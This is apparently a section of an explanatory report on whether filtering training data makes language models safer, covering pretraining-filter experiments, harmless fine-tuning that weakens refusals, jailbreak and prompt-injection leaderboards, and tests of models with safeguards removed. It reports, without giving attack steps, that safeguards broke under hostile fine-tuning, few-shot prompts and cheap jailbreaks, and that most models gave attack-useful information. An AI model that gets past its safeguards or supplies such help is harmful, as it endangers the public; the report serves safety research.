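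These tests covered only models that had no training as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size, and they used only multiple-choice questions. As with images, a failed attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also mentions a 2025 test in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, so the result may depend on how the filtering is done.

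### Models that never read toxic text

Filtering for harmful text in general gave a very different result. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that a classifier had scored from 0 (safest) to 5. They then trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and at that point all of them had low attack success rates. Next, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured the rates again:

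| Text in the original training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Also examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Also lessons on why harmful acts are wrong | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags on unsafe passages | 8.4% |

Training the model on only the safest text made it easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten text presents sensitive subjects with explanations of the harm involved, and the refusals come from text with scores of 4 and 5. Much of the improvement therefore came from adding text about harmful subjects. As in adversarial training, the model learns from the kind of input an attacker might later use.

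The five-point rise is less certain than the large fall further down the table. Keeping only the safest text also removes history, news and other material, so the model differs from the unfiltered one in more than its exposure to harmful text. The warning tags had to be present from the start of training. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%.

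O'Brien and colleagues independently tested two of these models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to about 1,200 steps of hostile fine-tuning. It was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which contain several examples for the model to follow. Both models largely withstood two other kinds of attack. Circuit breaking protected them well.

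### Removing knowledge and removing a tendency

To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. Precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily recover them. Being rude or going along with a request requires no rare facts, so a model can learn to do either from many ordinary texts or from a few examples in the prompt. Filtering should therefore work much better against dangerous knowledge than against bad tendencies.

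This also fits the analysis of the mixture. For insults, a few examples can be enough for the model to continue in the same way, so deleting abusive documents may not remove P₋. For specialised biology, a prompt can make the model willing to answer, but willingness alone won't make the answer correct. The theorem's behaviour score rates how bad a sentence is, so confident but useless instructions could count as bad behaviour even if they wouldn't help an attacker.

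The distinction is still a hypothesis, because no experiment has varied only the kind of text removed. The biology models were four times as large as the models in the toxic-text tests and had no training in refusal. They also answered questions with right answers, while in the toxic-text tests a language model graded replies to harmful requests. A fairer comparison would filter the same training text in both ways and test models of the same size for knowledge and compliance. Many real harms also involve both. Writing a convincing fraudulent letter takes some skill, but most of it is ordinary letter-writing, which no developer would want to remove.

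### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Even if the original training text is clean, later training can undo some of a model's safety. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Misalignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on six datasets and ran three automatic attacks on each version. These were the average attack success rates:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate |
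|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| General harmless instructions | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests and answers (two datasets) | 42.5% and 61.7% |

All four datasets without deliberately harmful answers raised the rate, but only by one to three percentage points. The results for each attack are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 requests per attack. The largest increase would then be seven more successes out of 240, which could be partly chance. With a single attack on two other models, such data raised the rate by at most 1.2 points, and in one case not at all. So this study shows at most a small effect.

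The effect was much larger in the *Safety Pretraining* experiment, where fine-tuning on mathematics nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model trained on unfiltered text. Models trained with the full method became only slightly more vulnerable. Mathematics problems don't reward a model for refusing harmful requests, so training on them may unintentionally weaken that habit. The biology models had no such habit to lose, and encyclopedia text did not contain the facts they lacked, which may be why harmless fine-tuning did not give them that knowledge.

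### How deployed models withstand hostile prompts

By late 2026, the best-protected models were much harder to misuse than others, though their safeguards still sometimes failed. In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

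Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and the developer never blocked the attacker, an attacker facing the 1.4% rate would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

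*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a report on the same tests by the news site iAfrica, adds that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. It also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes for someone else. Within 15 attacks, the most resistant model failed 2.3% of the time and the least resistant 94.3%.

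Safeguards have improved, at least in some models. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the institute's testers had found a way past the protections of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. A low attack success rate is not very useful if a model refuses everything, so the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

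None of these figures measures the effect of cleaner training text alone, because developers combine filtering with refusal training and programs that screen prompts and replies. Developers also filter for different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

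Filtering matters most when people can download a model and change it. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (October 2026) reported on a study by the research group Tech Against Terrorism, which put 627 requests to 134 models. All but two of the models gave information useful for an attack at least once, though a model could count as failing even if it refused most requests. The group also tested 13 models whose safeguards had been removed, and all 13 failed. It recommends that developers take hazardous knowledge out of training data, since removing a model's refusals doesn't give it facts it never learned.
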